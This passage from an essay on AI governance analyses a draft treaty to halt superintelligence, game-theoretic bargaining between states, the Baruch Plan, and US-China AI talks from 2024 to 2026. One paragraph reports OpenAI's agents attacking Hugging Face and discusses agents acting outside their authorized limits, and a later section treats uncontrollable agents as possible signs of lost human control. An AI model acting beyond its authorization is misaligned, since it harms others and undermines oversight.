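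A state that doubts the threshold exists would find the enforcement clauses harder to accept than one that expects it. Under the article on "protective actions", a state with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage another country's AI project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The country attacked would have agreed in advance not to regard a measured attack as a provocation. Another clause presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission aims to build a superintelligence, so a company that trained a translation model above the limits without permission would count as a threat to humanity. A government that expected no such threat might see the register of chip clusters as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering the chips together would make them easier to disable.

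The exit clause would become harder to use every year. As hospitals, banks and ministries came to depend on AI, surrendering the chips would do more damage, so a government that had succeeded in spreading AI could hardly leave. A state that expects a decisive threshold might welcome that, but one that doubts it would be accepting a permanent foreign hold over something it regards as basic infrastructure.

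How serious these risks are depends on who is signing. The United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council, which makes its decisions by consensus, so China could veto a cap on chip production or a tighter training limit. Each country could also veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, which is a serious weakness in a treaty meant for countries that distrust each other. Brazil or India would have no veto unless the council admitted them, and amendments agreed by the United States and China would bind them too.

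The preamble is an easier problem. In it, the signatories express alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone, although Scher and colleagues say that a state might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or misuse. Negotiators could delete that sentence without changing any of the treaty's limits. The presumption about unauthorized training would be harder to remove, because the case for using force depends on it.

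Waiting would make the treaty harder to accept for a state that doubts the threshold. The draft mostly leaves everyday AI use alone because, in August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate AI research, a treaty must also control what people use existing models for. Inspectors would then need to examine the ordinary services that such a state most wants to protect.

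### Paying a doubter to join

The three states in the earlier treaty example, A (soon and decisive), B (late but decisive) and C (soon but not decisive), can show when a deal is possible. They put the chance that a halt would prevent a decisive event at 0.72, 0.09 and 0.08 respectively. Suppose each state would lose 100 units in a decisive event, which suits a treaty about loss of control because everyone would suffer. Suppose also that a halt is certain to work if all three join and fails otherwise, and that each state loses 12 units by joining.

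A expects a net gain of 60 (72 − 12), B expects a net loss of 3 (9 − 12), and C expects a net loss of 4. If A pays B a little over 3 and C a little over 4, all three come out ahead by their own estimates, and A keeps nearly 53. C can sign without changing its mind about AI, because the payment more than offsets the loss it expects from a precaution it considers mostly unnecessary.

A might prefer to save the money by writing a milestone into the treaty, so that the halt starts only when tests show that the capability is near. At that point everyone agrees that it is coming, so B expects 90 − 12 = 78 from the halt and is glad to have signed, while C expects 10 − 12 = −2 and still wants to leave. The milestone resolves B's only doubt, which was when the capability would arrive, but C doubts that the arrival matters. Evidence that AI was escaping human control might persuade C, but by then a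 halt could be too late.

A has its own reason to be wary of a milestone. The milestone clause spares everyone the burden of a halt if the capability never comes close, which raises A's expected gain from 60 to 62.4 (0.8 × 78). But a chance of just over 3 percent that the halt started too late would cancel that benefit. B would gain from the clause even if the halt had an 80 percent chance of starting too late, because B would not want to sign a treaty without the clause.

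The results depend heavily on the cost of joining.

| Cost of joining | A now | B now | C now | B at the milestone | C at the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 4 | 3 | 85 | 5 |
| 9 | 63 | 0 | −1 | 81 | 1 |
| 12 | 60 | −3 | −4 | 78 | −2 |
| 30 | 42 | −21 | −22 | 60 | −20 |
| 80 | −8 | −71 | −72 | 10 | −70 |

If joining cost 5, all three states would join without payment. Between 8 and 10, C would refuse an immediate halt but accept one that started at the milestone. Milestone clauses therefore fail with C only when joining costs more than C could ever expect to gain. At 30, B and C would need a combined 43, slightly more than A's entire gain, so no set of payments would work. At 80, even A would rather wait. Exemptions for medicine or industry that made joining cheaper could therefore do more to get states to join than further argument about superintelligence.

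Joining could cost some states more than others. If it cost C 40 because its whole growth plan depended on better models, C would lose 32 overall. A could still compensate both partners and keep about 25.

Members could use threats instead of payments. The example assumes that C loses nothing by staying out, but under the draft, members generally could not sell AI chips to outsiders. If C lost 6 that way, it would join and accept a loss of 4. The threat could work on a small country that imports its chips, but it would be much less effective against China, which makes its own and whose participation the treaty needs.

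### What the numbers leave out

A generous offer can make C suspicious. C considers the capability mostly harmless, so it will wonder why its rival A would pay so much to stop it. If C thinks A privately agrees, the obvious explanation is that A wants to hold back C's economy, and a larger payment makes that explanation more convincing. C might more readily accept an offer of the same size from a neutral country.

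Chips would be the most attractive payment for a country trying to spread AI, but the chips that run a model for customers can also train a new one. A shipment of 100,000 H100s, at half their maximum speed, would reach the draft's ban in less than three hours. The payment would therefore make it easier for the recipient to break the treaty, and inspectors would have to watch the chips for as long as the chips worked. Money or medicine would be safer but might be worth less to C.

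Neither side could be sure the other would keep its word. Once C had registered its chips and stopped its largest projects, A might cut the payments, perhaps after an election. If A paid everything at the start, C might take the money and leave. Paying in instalments would limit both risks, but each instalment would be a new occasion for dispute.

The hardest problem would be enforcement after the treaty was signed. Suppose a company's secret training run has a 5 percent chance of producing the capability. A would put the expected damage at 4.5 (0.05 × 0.9 × 100), while C would put it at 0.5. If the run were worth 1 to the national economy, a government that agreed with A would stop it, while one that agreed with C would be tempted to ignore it. C might honour the treaty in every visible respect and still put its least experienced officials in charge of enforcement. Paying C to sign would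 not remove this temptation. The payments would have to depend on inspection results, and C would need to lose more from a discovered violation than its companies gained from an undiscovered one.

### A model in which states have different fears

States might also halt without payment if each feared a race enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use game theory to find the conditions for such a halt. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

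In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing gives a state a speed advantage, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control. Four variables decide what the states do:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, written here as *K*, where a safe win is worth 1;
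- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the outcome of the race less predictable.

A state will answer a pause with a pause if

K ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᵇ)p / (1 − s) − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races if

K ≥ sW(eᵇ − 1)p / (1 − s) − 1.

Here *s* is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, *b* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, and *p* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. For two equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the first condition requires *K* to be at least about 1.6, and the second requires it to be at least about 8.9.

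Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so bad that both states pause. In the Trust world, each prefers a mutual pause but will race if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. Subversion arises, for example, with the same *W* and *σ* if *K* is 2 and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning an equal contest. The leader will then pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard will race.

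The model gives both states the same *K*. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs to matter but leave them to future work. Putting a different *K* for each state into their formulas for two equal states gives a first answer.

| One state's *K* | The other state's *K* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Both pause |
| 10 | 5 | Both pause |
| 5 | 5 | Both pause if they trust each other |
| 5 | 1 | Both race |
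| 10 | 1 | The state at 10 pauses and the state at 1 races |

One doubter is enough to prevent a mutual pause. The other state joins the race if it is only fairly worried, and if it is terrified, it stops alone while the doubter carries on. The outcome also depends on what each state thinks the other believes. Two states at 5 could pause together, but if one wrongly took the other for a doubter, both would race.

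More uncertainty about the race makes agreement easier. If *σ* rises to 0.2, the values of *K* needed to meet the two conditions fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a state with a *K* of 1 would pause as long as its rival did.

A state that expects no threshold of either kind would also have a low *W*, because it thinks the winner of the race gains little. This makes it much more cooperative in the model. With *W* at 0.2 and *σ* back at 0.1, it would answer a pause with a pause even if *K* were zero. That result is too optimistic, because pausing has no downside in the model. When both states pause, one of them still collects the full prize of a safe win, and neither loses any growth in the meantime. The model therefore omits a diffusion-minded state's main reason to refuse, which the bargaining example represents by the cost of 12. It is more useful for studying states that disagree about danger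 than for studying states that want to keep using better AI.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *K* are rising. They cite open letters from scientists, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing concern, but none of it measures how much growth or military advantage a government would give up, and the model depends on that comparison.

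### The Baruch Plan and Stalin's doubts

Payments also give states a reason to lie about their beliefs. A government that secretly agreed with A could claim to share C's doubts and collect C's payment on top of the full benefit of the halt. A could try to expose such lies by offering a choice between an immediate halt with a payment of 4.1 and a halt that starts at the milestone with no payment. B would choose the milestone halt, which is worth 7.8 to it, over the immediate halt, which is worth 1.1. C would choose the immediate halt with the payment, but so would the secret believer, which gains 64.1 that way and 62.4 from the milestone halt.

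The first attempt to control nuclear weapons shows how hard it can be to tell what a government believes. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its nuclear resources at the beginning, while the United States would have given up its bombs at the end. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring countries to destroy their atomic bombs within three months, at a time when only the United States had any.

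In December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan then failed because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

During these negotiations, in September 1946, Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. Yet in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build one. An American diplomat who believed him might have concluded that he would give up the bomb for little in return.

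Stalin may nevertheless have meant part of what he said. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects and thought the Soviet Union could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He could have doubted that the bomb would win a war but still wanted one for bargaining, prestige or deterrence. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A negotiator therefore has to find out both whether a government expects a threshold and how much it wants the technology.

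A state's spending is usually better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches. One historian estimates that the Soviet bomb programme cost more than the American one, a heavy burden for a country recovering from invasion. But the United States knew little about the programme, and the first Soviet test in 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Large AI data centres are easier to see than a secret bomb project, but their purpose is harder to determine, as in China's case.

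The Americans were not straightforward either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and uranium supplies, and that Baruch's plan required it to show both before the United States committed itself. A government that doubts the danger of AI could easily suspect that a rival's warnings about extinction are also propaganda.

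The 2025 draft is fairer in this respect, because the United States and China would stop their largest training runs together and register their chips within the same 120 days. But it still involves what Zaidi and Dafoe call the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reveal a secret Soviet bomb programme would also have shown the Americans where to strike it. China might have the same worry about its data centres, and it would also have to disclose any chips that its companies had smuggled in.

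The failure of the Baruch Plan does not show that every such treaty will fail. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat it, including disputes over postwar Europe that had little to do with nuclear physics. They also argue that today's great powers know more about each other and that their interests are less sharply opposed. But the negotiators of 1946 had an easier task in one respect, because the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown everyone the danger.

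Some Americans wanted to impose the Baruch Plan on the Soviet Union by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. A state that rejected the 2025 draft and kept training large models might face a similar threat, because the article on protective actions applies to countries that never signed.

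## The talks on AI between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The 2025 draft treaty depends on the United States and China, and neither government has proposed anything like it. Since 2024 they have negotiated over much smaller questions: whether to talk about AI, what to call it, and which decisions to reserve for people.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The talks began with a summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Xi Jinping seemed serious about creating an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In May 2024 a large American delegation went to Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

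The Geneva talks may have failed because the two governments disagreed about whether a decisive AI threshold exists, with one afraid of losing control of AI and the other unconvinced, but the delegations' expertise and aims could also explain the failure. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also connect the failure to the make-up of the delegations. Diplomats who cannot judge a technical claim may call it theoretical whatever their government believes.

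Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A government that suspects a trap has reason to play down the danger even if it is privately worried, because admitting the danger would weaken its case against limits. The Chinese delegates' statements in Geneva are therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would estimate *d*, the chance that a capability proves decisive.

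A "chips for safety" deal also came up that year, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Singer writes that such a deal was rejected in 2024 and should be again. In the bargaining example above, a payment could bring a doubting state into a treaty. The equivalent here would be eased chip controls, which seem to have interested Beijing most, but Washington has so far refused to offer them in exchange for safety commitments.

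In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security, though he concedes it may sound like an easy win.

The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the quoted words cover only the decision to use the weapons. Both countries can still let AI interpret radar signals, track submarines or draw up options for a president, and a mistake at any of those stages could mislead whoever makes the decision. The narrow wording probably made agreement easier. The two countries also did not need to share a theory of AI, since someone who compares AI to electricity has no more reason to let it launch missiles than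 someone who fears superintelligence.

### The Beijing summit

Formal talks then stopped for almost two years. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue them but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI.

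Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. According to aisafetychina, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

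Anyone who believes that a criminal or terrorist group with a strong model could do serious harm has a reason to support Bessent's aim, whether or not they believe a decisive threshold exists. But the aim could put China at a disadvantage, because its companies publish models that anyone can download. By late September, Bessent was still saying that future discussions could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

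In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' summaries of the summit and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments promised strategic stability, but the White House presented the summit as a set of deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine. The AI dialogue also began as a shared commitment whose purpose each government could describe in its own way.

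### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Bessent had expected talks to start within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade consultations. Xinhua's report on the meeting, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end, and does not describe what they discussed.

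In a fact sheet on the results of the Washington summit, published late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November. The fact sheet does not define an incident, but Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in New York the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

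The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the telephone line. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company. Washington would have had nothing to report under a rule that covered only cross-border attacks, but a rule that covered any AI agents acting outside their authorized limits would have required it to tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure at a leading American laboratory, perhaps before it understood the failure itself. A government will not know how much secrecy it has given up until negotiators choose between such rules.

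An incident channel needs a threshold of severity. The two governments must agree on how much damage justifies a call, but they don't have to agree on whether some future system could dominate the world. In the aisafetychina newsletter, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives a good reason for having a channel: one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Quite ordinary software could cause such a mistake.

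### One dialogue with two names

China's statement called the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two days later, Guo called it an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported a weaker Chinese position, that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term.

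According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump wants all US government documents to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. His reason is unrelated to how capable the systems are. Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) reports that the countries adopted the new term for "applicable technologies". That phrase could limit the term to the most advanced systems, but in practice American officials use it for AI as a whole.

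A November article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, shows how confusing the terminology has become. It describes the United States and China as competing for leadership in "SI", meaning the AI that exists now. It then quotes Alexandr Wang, a co-author of "Superintelligence Strategy" and now Meta's chief AI officer, about a system that nobody has built. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In the same article, a member of Congress calls for a ban on artificial superintelligence, which could mean a ban on AI if the term is read as the administration uses it.

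The US government no longer officially uses "super intelligence" to mean a threshold. The dialogue's name is not evidence that either government expects a decisive capability. The broader meaning may make a threshold harder to argue for, because it implies that superintelligence is already being sold and nothing decisive has happened. The damage is limited, however, because a treaty can define its own terms. The 2025 draft relies on a definition and numerical limits on computation that would work whatever the technology is called.

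The two names also help, because each government can describe the meetings to its own public in the words it prefers, much as parties to an incompletely theorized agreement keep their separate reasons for it. Using two names works for an exchange of views, but it would fail for a limit on AI systems, because inspectors would have to know which systems the limit covered.

### The Shenzhen meeting

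On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent gave a speech on the coming talks. According to Mint's summary, he said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. He wanted them to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and establish a direct channel for serious incidents. The White House had announced the channel more than six weeks earlier, but Bessent still described it as an aim, so it was probably not yet working.

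Beijing might object to how the two countries share evaluation methods. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging these methods and reports of safety incidents. But according to aisafetychina, she warned in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into review and compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

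The treasury secretary described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the leaders agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the rule more narrowly, as forbidding any "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing one target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

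VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or presses a button after five seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The rule would offer little protection if such a commander could satisfy it by approving every recommendation.

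The leaders did put other promises in writing that week. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes a declaration by China, Russia and the United States that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence was already familiar, but a promise on military AI would have needed new wording, and every choice of word would have affected weapons that the United States and China are both building.

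Trump announced at the White House that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not describe the guardrails or say when negotiations would start.

### Whether the dialogue has met

The dialogue has met at most twice, once as part of trade talks and once as part of a summit, and it is unclear whether it has ever held a session of its own. The count depends on what qualifies as a meeting. The White House promised the "next" exchange by November, which implied that one had already taken place, presumably in New York. The Express Tribune described the November talks as the first. The Korea Times said the promised exchange was probably the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen.

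The two governments' talks on AI can be compared with the Board of Trade, which they also planned at the Beijing summit. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board already has a working group on agriculture and a $30 billion list of goods to discuss. Soybeans are easier to negotiate over than AI, but the difference in progress also shows what the governments can do when both want a result.

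### What the agreed measures assume

The table sorts what the two governments have agreed or discussed by how firmly they committed to each item and whether the item requires belief in either kind of decisive threshold.

| Measure | Form by the end of November 2026 | Does it require belief in a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Joint statement, 2024 | No, only that AI makes mistakes |
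| A government dialogue on AI | Written announcements by both | No |
| An incident channel | White House fact sheet, no definition of an incident | No, only that accidents could escalate |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview | No |
| Sharing methods for testing models | An aim in Bessent's speech | No, only that some models are dangerous |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | A possible subject, according to Bessent | No |
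| Responding to AI agents that nobody can control | A possible subject, according to Bessent | No, if the damage is local or temporary |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's announcement | Unknown |
| A cap or halt | No public proposal by either government | Usually, unless a doubter is paid to join |

Uncontrollable agents come closest to a threshold. A government could plan for them as it would for computer worms, which also spread without anyone directing them, and expect to recover afterwards. It could also see them as an early sign that people were about to lose control permanently. Both views justify an emergency procedure, but only the second gives a strong reason to stop training the next model.

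These measures require few concessions, so negotiators could have chosen them for that reason rather than because they could not agree about a threshold. A better test is whether the two governments accept measures that require larger concessions but no belief in a threshold, such as a precise written rule on military AI or a limit on publishing the weights of models with dangerous cyber abilities. They have agreed to neither, and the dispute over whether a threshold exists cannot explain why.

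### Why neither government will slow down

The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026), published in September, reported that Trump had repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development over the previous week, arguing that regulation would make the United States lose ground to China. Just after the summit he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

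His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objects to international control on principle. Stan quotes him as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Other senior officials told the Los Angeles Times that they doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with China.

A government that refuses to slow AI development can still accept some rules. It can require tests before a company releases a model, for example, while wanting the company to train the next one as fast as possible. Over the summer, the administration came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, and China already had a similar process. After Shenzhen, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

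Beijing's refusal is less direct. Xi speaks of safety and human control more readily than Trump does, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions in its headline on the September summit. But Chinese officials treat American talk of danger as part of the rivalry. When an AI researcher's warning set off a debate in the United States that month, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". According to an opinion article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, a China Daily editorial accused American AI companies of calling for a slowdown in order to halt China's progress.

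China wants international governance with the United Nations in a central role, which the United States rejects. Even if both governments wanted a cap, they would disagree about who should administer it.

Chinese suspicion has some basis in American policy. Before the Beijing summit, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of copying American models on an "industrial scale". Fudan University cites it as a sign of continuing pressure for tighter controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Bloomberg, in an article carried by Mint, reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also heads the Treasury.

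Beijing opposed the rule and threatened countermeasures. Chinese state media had already claimed that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). The economist Cui Fan said more moderately in Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its lead. Bessent has said much the same, telling CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

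### Did the threshold dispute prevent a cap?

The Geneva talks are the best evidence for that explanation. The American delegation arrived worried about runaway AI, and the Chinese delegation did not treat the worry as real. If Washington had proposed a cap then, China might well have rejected it for that reason. But the published accounts describe a discussion of risks in which neither side proposed a cap.

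By 2026, at least some powerful people in Beijing had become more worried. In September, China's spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Singer adds that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's. If disbelief had been the main obstacle to a cap, this growing worry should have brought one closer, but it helped bring about a dialogue instead. This evidence is imperfect, because an official who fears for the Party's rule may still doubt that humanity could lose control, which would be a more serious event.

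The American government's position is harder to reconcile with the explanation. On 20 November, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", which is close to the dominance doctrine. A leader who believes that doctrine has a strong reason to oppose a cap, because stopping might let a rival win. The model by Roussel and colleagues supports the same conclusion if the leader also has little fear of a catastrophe. Trump's description of AI as almost completely good suggests that this is true of him.

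The slogan is weak evidence of Trump's views. At the same press conference, he was open to selling China older chips and said that if America refused to sell chips, "they'll make them themselves", which suggests that he expects the technology to spread. He may hold both this view and the one the slogan implies, or neither with much conviction, and his administration is divided over how far to restrict China.

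For these reasons, competition and distrust explain the absence of a cap better than the dispute over whether a decisive threshold exists. Both would apply either way, and they also explain why less demanding measures remain vague. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) take a similar view of the politics in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*. They argue that neither country is ready to slow down, though the two have plenty to discuss.

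The threshold dispute may still matter later, because nobody has tested it. In the earlier treaty example, the problem begins when a state that expects a decisive threshold asks a state that doubts it to stop, and no such request has become public in the talks since 2024. If a future American government proposed a verifiable cap and offered to ease its chip controls in return, a Chinese refusal would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's beliefs than anything its delegates said in Geneva.
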